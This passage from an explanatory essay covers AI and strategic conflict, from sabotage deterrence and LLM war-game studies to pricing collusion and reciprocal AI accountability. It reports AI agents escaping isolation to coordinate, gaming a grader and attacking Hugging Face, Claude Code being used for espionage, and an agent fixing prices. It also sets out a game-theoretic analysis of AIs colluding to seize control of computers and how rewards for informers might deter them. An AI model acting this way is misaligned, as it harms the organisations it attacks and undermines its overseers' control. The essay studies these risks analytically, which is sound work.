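A commitment problem can also arise when striking first brings a large advantage. In the earlier example of a territory worth 100, if whichever side attacks first has a 65 per cent chance of winning and fighting costs each side 10, attacking first is worth 65 − 10 = 55 to each. No division of the territory can give both sides 55, so none will satisfy both. At this cost of fighting, the same is true whenever the first attacker's chance of winning exceeds 60 per cent.

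AI might increase the advantage of striking first by finding hidden missile launchers or by disabling a rival's communications before it can respond. It could also give leaders less time to check whether an attack is real. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. An automated response might have left him no time to make that judgment.

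Faster analysis can also give leaders more time to think. If an AI system sorts through sensor data in 30 seconds instead of five minutes, they gain four and a half minutes. They are less likely to use that time if they expect the other side to act before it runs out.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

The best-known plan for managing these dangers among states is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (the former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

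Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. If the project works, its owner might be able to dominate them, and if the owner loses control of the system, everyone might suffer. Hendrycks and colleagues think both prospects are so bad for rivals that they would act before the project was finished. In their account, rivals would begin with spying, then secretly spoil training runs through hackers or insiders. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on power plants and cooling systems, or bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the major powers are already largely in this position, because AI projects are much easier to sabotage than to protect.

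The threat resembles the preventive attack in the earlier example, but B would attack the AI project instead of starting a full war. Suppose sabotage lowers B's payoff by 2 and keeps its later chance of winning at 0.5. The two sides can then split everything evenly, leaving B with 550 − 2 = 548, which is better than the 540 it would get from war. A gains nothing from a project that B will ruin, so it has no reason to start one, and if the threat deters A, no sabotage takes place.

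For state B to deter state A from building a dangerous AI system, B has to see that A is building one and be able to stop it in time. A has to know which projects B would stop and believe that B would act. A also has to believe that B will leave it alone if it avoids those projects, since otherwise A gains nothing by holding back. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend that states make the steps of escalation clear, agree which projects are acceptable and explore AI-assisted inspections. They also recommend putting large data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

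In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, doubt that rivals could see enough of each other's AI work, or do enough damage to it, for sabotage to succeed. A training run for a dangerous model may look like one for a better chatbot, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. An important advance might also come from an idea that needs little new hardware. A state could spread its work over many data centres, or keep copies of its models so that it could start again after an attack.

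In the example, sabotage is worth much less to B if it is unreliable. Suppose it works only half the time, and B learns of a failure too late to do anything else. Its value to B is 0.5 × 550 + 0.5 × 310 − 2 = 428, well below the 540 from an immediate war. In practice, war between nuclear powers would be so destructive that B might still prefer sabotage, or do nothing. But if sabotage often fails, the threat of it wouldn't reliably deter A, and B could be tempted to strike early and hard.

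Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered their critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that rivals do not need perfect information, because a state considering a very expensive project would have to take even a moderate risk of sabotage seriously. Large AI projects also employ many people and depend on computers that spies can break into. They say no state should pursue AI that improves itself with little human involvement, since this is the most likely route to a sudden lead. They add that states will feel threatened by such a project whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy, so it is better to discuss the threat in advance than to discover it in a crisis.

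The last reply is the most convincing. A state that expects a rival to gain permanent power over it will at least consider sabotage, and talking about this beforehand could prevent a misunderstanding. But the proposed line is less clear than it sounds, because AI already does part of the work of building new AI and human involvement shrinks gradually. Two governments could easily disagree about when someone had crossed it.

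Past attacks on nuclear programmes are also a mixed precedent. Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) argues that the attack pushed Iraq into a secret and more determined weapons programme. The Stuxnet computer worm, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant without starting a war, but Iran later rebuilt and expanded its capacity. These cases suggest that sabotage can delay a nuclear programme, but they provide less support for the idea that a standing threat of sabotage would persuade a state not to start one.

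### Language models in simulated crises

Armed forces could fight over who controls AI, and they could also use it for advice during a crisis. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each simulation, eight copies of one language model played the governments of eight fictional countries for 14 turns. Each copy could choose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tried five models in three situations: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack.

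All five models showed some escalation, including in the neutral situation, and they often built up arms in response to one another. Nuclear attacks were rare, and were most common with GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. In one run, its stated reason for a nuclear attack was that it had the weapons. These models are now far out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

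Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models and a more detailed game in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played the leader of a fictional state with nuclear weapons. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total. The crises were over issues such as alliances, scarce resources and the survival of a government. Some games had a known deadline and others were open-ended.

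In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a real action. The two could differ, so a model could signal restraint while preparing an attack. The actions ranged from complete surrender through protests and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. The models could use earlier turns to judge whether an opponent's actions matched its signals. To imitate accidents, the game sometimes made an action more severe than the model had chosen.

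| Result | Games |
|---|---|
| At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon (one meant for the battlefield) | 20 of 21 (95%) |
| All-out nuclear war | 3 of 21 (14%) |
| A side surrendered or gave way completely | None |

Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war in one game. In the other two, an accident turned an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. Losing models sometimes reduced the violence, but they did not give in. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to retreat. Conflicts moved faster when both sides found each other's threats credible, although credible threats are supposed to deter.

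The models behaved quite differently. Claude won two-thirds of its games against the other two. At low levels of conflict it usually did what it had signalled, but once nuclear weapons were involved, its actions often went further than its signals. GPT-5.2 was cautious in open-ended games and won none of them against the other models. With a deadline it became much more aggressive and won three-quarters of its games. This resembles the last-round problem in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A test without a deadline could have made GPT-5.2 look much safer than it was.

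The 95 per cent figure is weak evidence of how often real governments would use nuclear weapons. There were only 21 games, and no people played the same game for comparison. Each model acted alone, without generals, allies or voters, and could not lose anything it cared about, as a leader can. The rules also affected the results. Of the 20 games with a tactical nuclear strike, 17 ended without all-out war, so a model could use one and still hope to win. Real leaders have treated even a single nuclear strike as far more dangerous.

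In an earlier study, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts working in teams, and had language models simulate the same teams. The experts and the models broadly agreed on how to respond but differed on many particular actions, and the models' responses could be more aggressive. These results are consistent with a modest worry that a leader with ten minutes to decide might accept an AI's recommendation that a group of experts with more time would have rejected. This could happen even if no government ever lets a model launch a weapon.

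### Spies and criminals with AI agents

AI agents are already taking part in cyberattacks. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into computer systems. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the attacks to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, but China denied this. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

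The operators told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security company and split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude then examined the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by value. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at four to six important decisions in each attack. Claude made mistakes, such as claiming to have found passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Outside researchers complained that Anthropic published too little technical detail for others to test these claims.

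A state backed this group, but criminals can use the same tools. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded 500,000 dollars. A few people with an AI subscription may soon be able to do work that once needed a skilled team, though defenders can use AI too.

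Fearon's theory does not fit such groups well. States can bargain with each other because they have territory, leaders and something to lose. A small criminal group may have none of these, and if it rents computing power from an ordinary company, it has no data centre of its own that a state could threaten to bomb. The greater danger for states is that they might blame one another for these groups' attacks. If criminals shut down a country's hospitals during a military crisis, its government could reasonably suspect its rival and retaliate before it learned who was responsible.

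The attacker might be an AI agent rather than a person. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Australia said an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If an American agent broke into a Chinese military network, Beijing could not easily tell whether the break-in was accidental or ordered.

### American and Chinese talks on AI

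The United States and China have begun to discuss this problem. The Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and the American treasury secretary Scott Bessent led a first round of talks on AI in September 2026, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Their statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House used "super intelligence", or SI, President Trump's preferred name for AI. They also differ slightly on the timing of the next meeting, which the White House promised by November and China promised in November.

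An incident channel could help with the information problem by letting a government that discovers an escaped agent warn its rival before the rival finds the damage and assumes it was an attack. But a government that had attacked on purpose would also want to call it an accident, so a warning is more convincing if it arrives early and includes technical evidence. Sharing that evidence may reveal secrets, and Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel's survival would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

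Triolo also pointed out that each government first needs a way to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree which incidents are serious enough to pass on. He suggested that an agent gaining unauthorised access to the other country's websites might qualify, while Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that, as of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

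Military contacts have continued separately. American and Chinese defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, including new channels and how to use them quickly, according to UDN's *深圳APEC「川習三會」前 中美政黨、軍事加強對話* (2026).

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on 10 November Bessent set out his aims for the AI dialogue, in which he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Six days later, the American government restricted Chinese access to advanced chips through rented computers abroad, and China objected. Such rules may keep dangerous systems out of a rival's hands or reduce the risk of being overtaken. But if they work, they also widen the American lead, which gives China more reason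 to fear the kind of shift in power that makes a preventive attack attractive.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. This went beyond Xi and President Biden's promise in November 2024 to keep people in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

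The new promise is much weaker than it sounds. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appeared in no written statement after the talks. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that China's foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI but not limits on military systems. Nobody has explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation, or how either country could check what the other does. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders could come to rely on a machine's recommendations under the pressure of war. A person who has only seconds to approve hundreds of targets may be involved without deciding very much.

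UDN reported that both governments had confirmed the next round of AI talks for 27 November. As of early December, there seems to be no public account of whether the talks took place, and neither government appears to have announced that the incident channel is working.

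## What AI agents do when they meet one another

An AI model that plays a government in a simulated crisis faces a rival trying to beat it. Interactions between AI agents can also go wrong in calmer settings, such as when they share a road or sell the same product. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory games with a few agents. Some comes from real markets, where simpler pricing programs have competed for years, and some from an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together against a real company.

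### Two good rules on one road

In the driving experiment by Hammond and colleagues, two copies of GPT-3.5 shared the goal of letting an emergency vehicle through, but they usually failed because one pulled over to the right and the other to the left. A third model described each scene to them.

Each trained model could have done well among drivers who shared its rule, so testing it alone might not have revealed the problem. The danger depends on the proportion of cars following each rule. If a share q of cars follows one rule and the rest follow the other, two cars that meet at random will follow different rules with probability 2q(1 − q). That is 18 per cent when q is a tenth and 50 per cent when q is a half.

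Agents with the same goal can usually avoid such a clash by talking. One announces which way it will turn, and the other has every reason to believe it and go the same way. The problem should therefore persist mainly where agents have to act in a split second or where communication is impractical. The failure rate can't be used to predict failures on real roads, because the researchers deliberately created the clash by training the models on opposite rules, and GPT-3.5 is now very old.

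### Five agents and a lake

When agents want different things, talking may not be enough to make them cooperate. GovSim, a test by Piatti and colleagues (2024), asked groups of language models to share a fishing lake, share a pasture or limit pollution. Of the 15 models they tested, the best kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of runs.

*Theory of Scene* (2026) uses a simple version in which the lake holds up to 100 fish. In each of up to 12 rounds, every agent privately chooses how many to catch. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit, and the lake collapses if the number falls below 5. Each agent is told to catch as much as possible over the long run. Five agents can safely take 10 fish each in every round, because the remaining 50 grow back to 100. The table shows what happens if they take more.

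| Each agent tries to catch | Lake collapses in | Each agent's total catch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 a round | Never | 120 |
| 11 a round | Round 4 | 39 |
| 12 a round | Round 3 | 32 |
| 20 a round | Round 1 | 20 |

If every agent takes 11 fish per round instead of 10, each agent's total falls by about two-thirds. Even if only one agent takes 11 while the other four take 10, the lake collapses in round 6, and that agent ends up with at most 66 fish instead of 120.

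Early overfishing is therefore a mistake even for a selfish agent. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most GovSim failures to the models' inability to work out the long-term effects of what they take. It also cites later work in which agents did better when they explicitly considered future consequences. Greed is a better explanation near the end of the game. An agent that knows round 12 is the last can take 60 fish instead of 10 if the others still hold back. If the others expect this, they can stop holding back much earlier, as players do in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round.

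The original GovSim announced every agent's catch and let the agents negotiate between rounds. Piatti and colleagues found that this communication was critical to cooperation. Fifty fish can be divided in many ways, so agents that each choose a reasonable-looking share without consulting the others can easily take 55 in total. The agents also did better when reminded what would happen if everyone took the same amount. *Theory of Scene* removes both the communication and the reminder, so its agents can use only the state of the lake and the record of past catches.

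A newer version, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), tests whether agents can govern themselves. Five agents fish, discuss possible rules, write them as short computer programs and vote on them. A rule can penalise excessive catches, move resources between agents or expel an agent. In the hardest setting, fishing alone cannot support all five. The agents readily wrote rules that would have saved the group by expelling members, but they almost never passed them.

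People might vote the same way, so this isn't obviously a fault. Still, a group can talk a problem through, find a solution and then fail to adopt it. The researchers could also steer how willing the agents were to sacrifice themselves or others. This supports the view in *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) that tests should specify the setting in which agents interact rather than treat cooperation as a fixed property of a model.

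### How pricing programs keep prices high

Overfishing hurts the agents that do it, whereas high prices benefit the sellers and hurt their customers. Two sellers can keep prices high without an agreement if each expects the other to respond to a price cut.

Suppose a product costs 6 to make and two shops both charge 10 for it. They split 100 customers a day, so each earns 200. A shop that cuts its price to 9 gets all the customers and earns 300. If its rival responds the next day and the price falls to 7 for good, each shop then earns only 50 a day. The first shop has made an extra 100 on the day of the cut, but it makes 150 less on every later day.

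Now suppose both shops use programs that check each other's prices every hour of a ten-hour day. The shop that cuts its price earns 30 in the first hour instead of 20, then 5 an hour for the other nine, so it makes 75 that day instead of 200. Faster price changes discourage competition here, even though they might seem good for customers.

The idea that programs might learn by themselves to collude on prices dates from around 2015, according to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026). It became a major topic after Calvano and colleagues published *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Their programs repeatedly set prices in a simulated market using Q-learning, in which a program tries different actions, estimates how much reward each one leads to, and gradually settles on those that seem best. The programs could not communicate and nobody told them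 to cooperate, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price.

When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both prices then gradually rose again. This temporary price war is important evidence of punishment, because programs can also charge high prices just because they have not learned that undercutting is profitable. Hammond and colleagues mention two simple bots on Amazon that raised the price of a biology textbook to 24 million dollars in 2011. Neither bot was punishing the other. One kept its price just below its rival's, while the rival kept its price about 27 per cent above the first bot's, so each round of changes pushed both prices up.

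Language models can reach high prices without learning from scratch in each market. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes what Fish and colleagues call the first experimental test of this. Their pricing agents quickly settled above the competitive level without being told to collude, partly to avoid starting a price war. Small changes in the instructions had a large effect. For example, agents charged less when reminded that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. An owner could therefore raise prices through instructions that never mention collusion.

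These experiments may exaggerate the danger. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that they usually put nearly identical agents in very simple markets. In the paper's model, high prices are harder to sustain when one agent is less patient than the other. The same is true of the two shops that change prices once a day. If an owner values each day's profit at a fraction d of the previous day's, the price war costs that owner 150d/(1 − d) in total, which is more than the 100 gained from the price cut if d is above 0.4. An owner who needs cash urgently might have a d of 0.3 and cut the price anyway, so a patient rival cannot count on high prices lasting.

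Real markets provide better evidence that the problem exists outside the laboratory. At the German petrol stations, pricing algorithms raised margins by 9 per cent across all markets with some competition, and by 28 per cent in those with only two stations. This fits the theory of expected retaliation, because a station with one rival knows exactly who undercut it. Hammond and colleagues also cite evidence of collusion among programs competing to have their offer shown most prominently on the largest online marketplace in Belgium and the Netherlands.

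Those programs were much simpler than today's AI agents. Language models are now starting to set prices too, and *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* notes that Delta Air Lines has announced that it uses generative AI to set some domestic fares. The laboratory results may therefore soon matter to ordinary customers, although Delta's announcement is not evidence of collusion.

### When AI agents do the buying too

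AI agents that shop for people could change what sellers compete over. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market in which some agents represent customers and others represent businesses. The agents search, negotiate and pay. The best models came close to an ideal result when finding suitable businesses was easy. But every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, so answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality.

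A restaurant in such a market would gain more from replying faster than from cooking better. Its rivals would then have to speed up too, and much of the effort would only determine who won, as in Tullock's lobbying contest. *Institutional AI* cites related work in which platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that together exploited shopping agents' biases, so customers lost out without any agreement to exploit them. The paper describes other simulations in which companies run by language models with lasting memory divided up markets without messaging one another.

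Agents that can send messages may also fix prices openly. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, AI agents run competing vending machines and can email one another. The company reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had persuaded its competitors to fix prices. The agents' instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise their final bank balance, so the test indicates what a capable agent might do under reckless instructions, but not how often it would fix prices under ordinary ones.

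### Mistakes that pass from agent to agent

Agents also pass work to one another, and small errors can add up. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 BuzzFeed news articles in different styles, such as humorous or for teenagers. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each original article. GPT-3.5 answered about 96 per cent of them correctly from the text at first, but fewer than 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite.

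Losing about 6 per cent of the remaining correct answers at each step is enough to produce this decline, so an editor who compared only two successive versions might see nothing alarming. Some of the loss may be harmless, because a comic version can leave out a fact without getting it wrong. There were also no human rewriters for comparison. The loss would be more serious in a chain of agents that passed on instructions, since the last agent might carry out a task that nobody had asked for.

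Deliberate manipulation can spread much faster. In another simulation that Hammond and colleagues describe, a single harmful image spread through a network of up to a million agents, and the number of steps this took grew only logarithmically with the network's size. If every affected agent passed the image to one new agent at each step, the number affected would double each time and exceed a million after 20 steps. Agents built on the same model are especially vulnerable, because whatever fools one will probably fool the others.

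### Unsanctioned cooperation at OpenAI

In early July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test their hacking ability. It meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate on an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 later joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

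These agents cooperated without authorisation, and on a far larger scale than in any of the laboratory games above. This was not collusion in the strict sense, because OpenAI wanted them to work separately rather than compete. Many had tasks they could not complete in the permitted way, so they looked for a way to trick the program grading them. A single general trick would have helped them all, so their interests overlapped much more than those of five agents sharing a lake.

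The agents soon developed conventions for working together. They used words such as HOLD and VETO to stop one another from interfering with shared work, and a few became coordinators. The most active early coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was working, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. When an agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding, a teammate announced a countdown, received no veto and took over, and the first agent later thanked it.

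Coordination did not always go so well. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then went ahead when nobody replied. Another accidentally impersonated a colleague and set off an unwanted action. Some agents then began signing their messages.

Some agents volunteered for experiments that could only help others and might ruin their own chance of passing. Recruiters pressured agents that were close to the end of their runs. METR did not notice any free-riding, although in a social dilemma we would expect many agents to leave such risks to others. Some volunteers had little to lose, because they thought the grader would fail them anyway. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

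Much of this work rested on the mistaken belief that the grader would check how the agents had obtained their answers, as well as whether the answers were correct. The agents had drawn this belief from a research paper about the test, but OpenAI had not included that check. They had worked out within hours how to produce correct answers and could have passed by submitting them. An agent stopped running once it submitted, so it could not easily tell the others whether it had passed. The group dealt better with errors that events could expose. For example, after one agent predicted a wave of system restarts on very little evidence, other agents quickly rejected the prediction when it failed.

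Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90 per cent joined the attack anyway. One agent called it malicious and stayed out. These figures cover only agents that had already chosen to use the board, so they don't show how the rest of the tens of thousands of agents would have behaved.

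METR also had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help other agents or the group (an agent could have several reasons). METR had no time to check these classifications in detail. It also warns that the AI model it used to read most of the records may have made the agents look more coordinated than they were.

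OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the agents used unauthorised channels, and adds that they were operating under reduced safeguards. OpenAI's technical report says agents had already been communicating in unexpected ways in May. METR mentions reports of similar improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents. The July incident is therefore good evidence that capable agents can organise themselves without permission, but weak evidence of how often publicly available agents will do so.

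### Instructions, shared training and newer models

The agents' instructions do not easily explain why they cooperated. OpenAI had told them to use one specific method, and some agents noted in their reasoning that nothing in the task asked them to help one another. But once they reached the message board, they may have treated requests from other agents as new instructions. An OpenAI researcher also told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so we don't know how much training contributed to it.

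Newer models may also be better at organising themselves. The best models of 2024 often failed to keep a small group within a simple fishing limit, while the agents of 2026 ran projects involving hundreds of agents. However, the July agents mostly had the same goal, which made cooperation easier. Rerunning GovSim with the newer models would give a much fairer comparison.

Training can also produce large differences between models of the same generation. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents repeatedly played a social dilemma, and later generations of agents could inherit successful strategies. Claude agents cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. GPT-4 agents started at around 70 per cent and declined, while Gemini agents were often below 60 per cent. All three models are old, so these figures are not a reliable basis for ranking the companies' current products.

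Laboratory games often use copies of a single model. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does this in GovSim so that differences in ability do not create leaders and followers. This is a sensible control, but many real markets will mix agents from different companies, which may find it harder to cooperate. About 95 per cent of the agents in the July attack were copies of one internal OpenAI model. They often understood very short messages that seemed to lack essential context, and METR suggests this was because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

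Copies may also have a more unusual reason to cooperate, which is that each expects the other to choose as it does. Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma between the two AI companies once, against an agent that makes the same choice as it does with probability p. Its expected payoff is 3p if it cooperates and p + 5(1 − p) if it defects, so cooperating looks better once p exceeds 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Evidential decision theory, which judges a choice by what it indicates about the world, supports this reasoning. Critics reply that the agent's choice does not cause its copy to do anything, so defecting still gives it a higher payoff whatever the copy does. METR's findings suggest that the agents in July had more ordinary motives, since most of them expected to learn something useful about the grader.

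## Whether powerful AIs would keep one another in check

OpenAI's agents cooperated in July 2026 even though the company had tried to keep them apart, but several proposals for AI safety need powerful AIs to expose one another's misconduct. This is called reciprocal accountability, where rivals of similar strength are restrained because they can detect and penalise one another's wrongdoing. The idea comes from human institutions. A patient usually can't tell whether a surgeon has made a careless mistake, but another surgeon can, and the patient's lawyer has good reason to find one who will testify. Similarly, if AIs become too fast and too capable for people to follow, other AIs may be the only ones able to catch them cheating.

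### Names, addresses and rewards

In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, David Brin proposes keeping AIs in check by extending to them the regulated rivalry of courts and markets. He thinks people usually imagine AI in one of three forms: a few companies and governments run it, it spreads everywhere in countless copies, or it merges into one all-powerful machine. He compares these to feudalism, chaos and despotism. He would rather encourage AIs to become separate individuals of roughly equal strength that compete for rewards.

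To hold an AI responsible, people have to know which AI did what, and that is difficult when a program can copy itself in seconds. Brin therefore wants every AI above some level of ability to have a registered name and to keep a small part of itself, which he calls a Soul Kernel, in a specific piece of hardware. The rest of the AI could run anywhere. A bank that received an order from an AI could contact the kernel to confirm which AI had sent it. A weaker AI would need a registered one to vouch for it. Guy Huntington, an identity consultant whose work Brin discusses, thinks a major institution could run such a register purely in software. Brin prefers hardware because a clever AI might forge a digital code or break encryption that people believe is secure.

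AIs that exposed wrongdoing would earn extra memory, processing power or access to physical resources. Nobody would have to define every kind of wrongdoing beforehand, and the watchers would improve as fast as the AIs they watched. Brin does not think regulators could keep up, so he relies on banks, shops and other AIs refusing to deal with any AI that lacks a kernel. But a bank that served these AIs would gain the business that others turned away, so the refusal would probably need some legal backing.

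The proposal has other gaps. A kernel can confirm which AI placed an order, but not whether the same AI is also running secret copies on rented computers. Rewarding informers with processing power would make the most successful ones stronger and gradually undo the equality that Brin wants. Brin also concedes in *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AIs might find it hard to stay separate enough to compete sincerely, even though they could split into independent units whenever they liked.

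He hopes they will choose to do so, because open, competitive societies have created far more wealth than hierarchies. But an AI may care more about its own share than about the total. If twenty equal AIs shared an economy worth 1,000, each would have 50. An AI that seized everything and shrank the economy to 100 would have twice as much as it had under equal sharing.

### Services instead of agents

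Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that people can have extremely capable AI without building one agent that pursues broad goals of its own. Under his alternative, Comprehensive AI Services, developers would build many systems that each do a limited job, and one of those jobs would be developing new services. A translation system might need extensive knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but its task ends when it has translated the text, so it has no obvious reason to acquire money or to stop anyone from switching it off. It also doesn't need the tools to redesign itself, and its developers can test a fixed product before they sell it.

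In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler applies this to large projects. Suppose a government wants to protect its power grid from hackers. Several AIs propose competing plans and criticise one another's. Officials choose a plan with advice from other AIs that compete to find faults in the proposals. Specialised agents each carry out a small part of it, with a set budget and deadline, while separate systems monitor the work and report to the officials. The officials could rely on the result without trusting any single AI, as long as the AIs did not collude to deceive them.

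Drexler lists conditions that make such collusion easier or harder.

| Easier | Harder |
|---|---|
| Only a few AIs have to take part | Many AIs have to take part |
| The plot works even if some refuse | One refusal ruins the plot |
| The AIs have similar histories and goals | They have different histories and opposing goals |
| Any AI can message any other | Information flows through a few limited channels |
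| They decide repeatedly and see what the others do | Each decides once and sees little of the others |
| They all know that these conditions hold | They don't share knowledge of their situation |

He argues that good engineering already favours the conditions on the right. Several different AIs will usually propose better plans than one, and a varied group of critics will find more faults. Any one of those critics could also expose a deception.

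The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly copies of one model and could message one another freely, so their conditions were much closer to those on the left. Their cooperation is therefore not a fair test of Drexler's design, but it suggests that the design may be hard to maintain, since OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents.

AI has also developed differently from the collection of services that Drexler described in 2019. A few companies sell general-purpose models, and customers run huge numbers of copies of each for all kinds of work. A company can still give each copy a narrow role, but a proposer and a critic built on the same model are not very independent.

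### What an informer would have to earn

Suppose several AIs could work together to seize control of the computers they run on. For each of them, success is worth 100 and failure is worth −50. If the plot has a 60 per cent chance of success, the expected value of joining is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40. An AI that neither joins nor reports the plot gets 0. If people offer a reliable reward worth more than 40 for reporting the plot, each AI does better by reporting it, and the plot breaks down.

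The reward can be smaller if the plotters distrust one another. Suppose a plot needs ten AIs, a single report ruins it, and each AI thinks that each of the others has a 5 per cent chance of reporting the plot. The chance that the other nine all keep quiet is 0.95⁹, or 63 per cent, which lowers the plot's chance of success from 60 to 38 per cent and the value of joining to about 7. With twenty AIs, the chance of success falls to 23 per cent and joining has a negative value even without a reward.

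However, control of the world's computers could be worth far more to an AI than any reward people would offer, since they can hardly offer it more than it could take from them. If the prize were 10,000 instead of 100, joining would be worth 5,980 at the original odds, and the reward would have to exceed that.

Developers might instead build AIs that gain little from having more power. If an AI valued all amounts of power above a certain point equally, a larger amount would not tempt it more. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest something like this in a draft paper on how many superintelligences to expect. They would cap how much an AI can value any outcome, for instance by making it care much less about the distant future than about the present. This would help a great deal if it worked, but developers can't yet give a language model precise values of this kind.

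The promise of a reward also has to be credible. If the plot succeeds despite the report, the people who made the promise can no longer pay. Suppose a report stops the plot only half the time, the reward is 60, and victorious plotters punish the informer with a loss of 50. Reporting is then worth 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 50 = 5, much less than the 40 the AI would get from joining the plot. If the plot fails, the owners might still keep the reward for themselves or switch off the informer because they no longer trust it, and the AI could not sue them. People could reduce this commitment problem by reliably paying small rewards long before anything large is at stake.

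Copies of one model may all make the same decision, which weakens the effect of distrust. If each of fifty independent AIs has a 5 per cent chance of reporting a plot, the chance that none reports it is 8 per cent. If the fifty are copies that always make the same decision, the chance is 95 per cent, the same as for one AI. With ten copies each of five different models, it is 77 per cent. Even models from different companies may be less independent than they look, because they learn from much of the same text.

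Finally, people have to judge the reports. Suppose an AI claims that a rival has hidden a flaw in a chip design, and no engineer can follow the evidence. If the engineers reward every accusation, AIs can gain by framing one another. If they use an automatic checker, it will also make mistakes. If only one design in a hundred has a hidden flaw, and the checker flags 90 per cent of flawed designs and 5 per cent of sound ones, about 85 per cent of its warnings are false alarms. Asking other AIs to judge brings back the problem of collusion.

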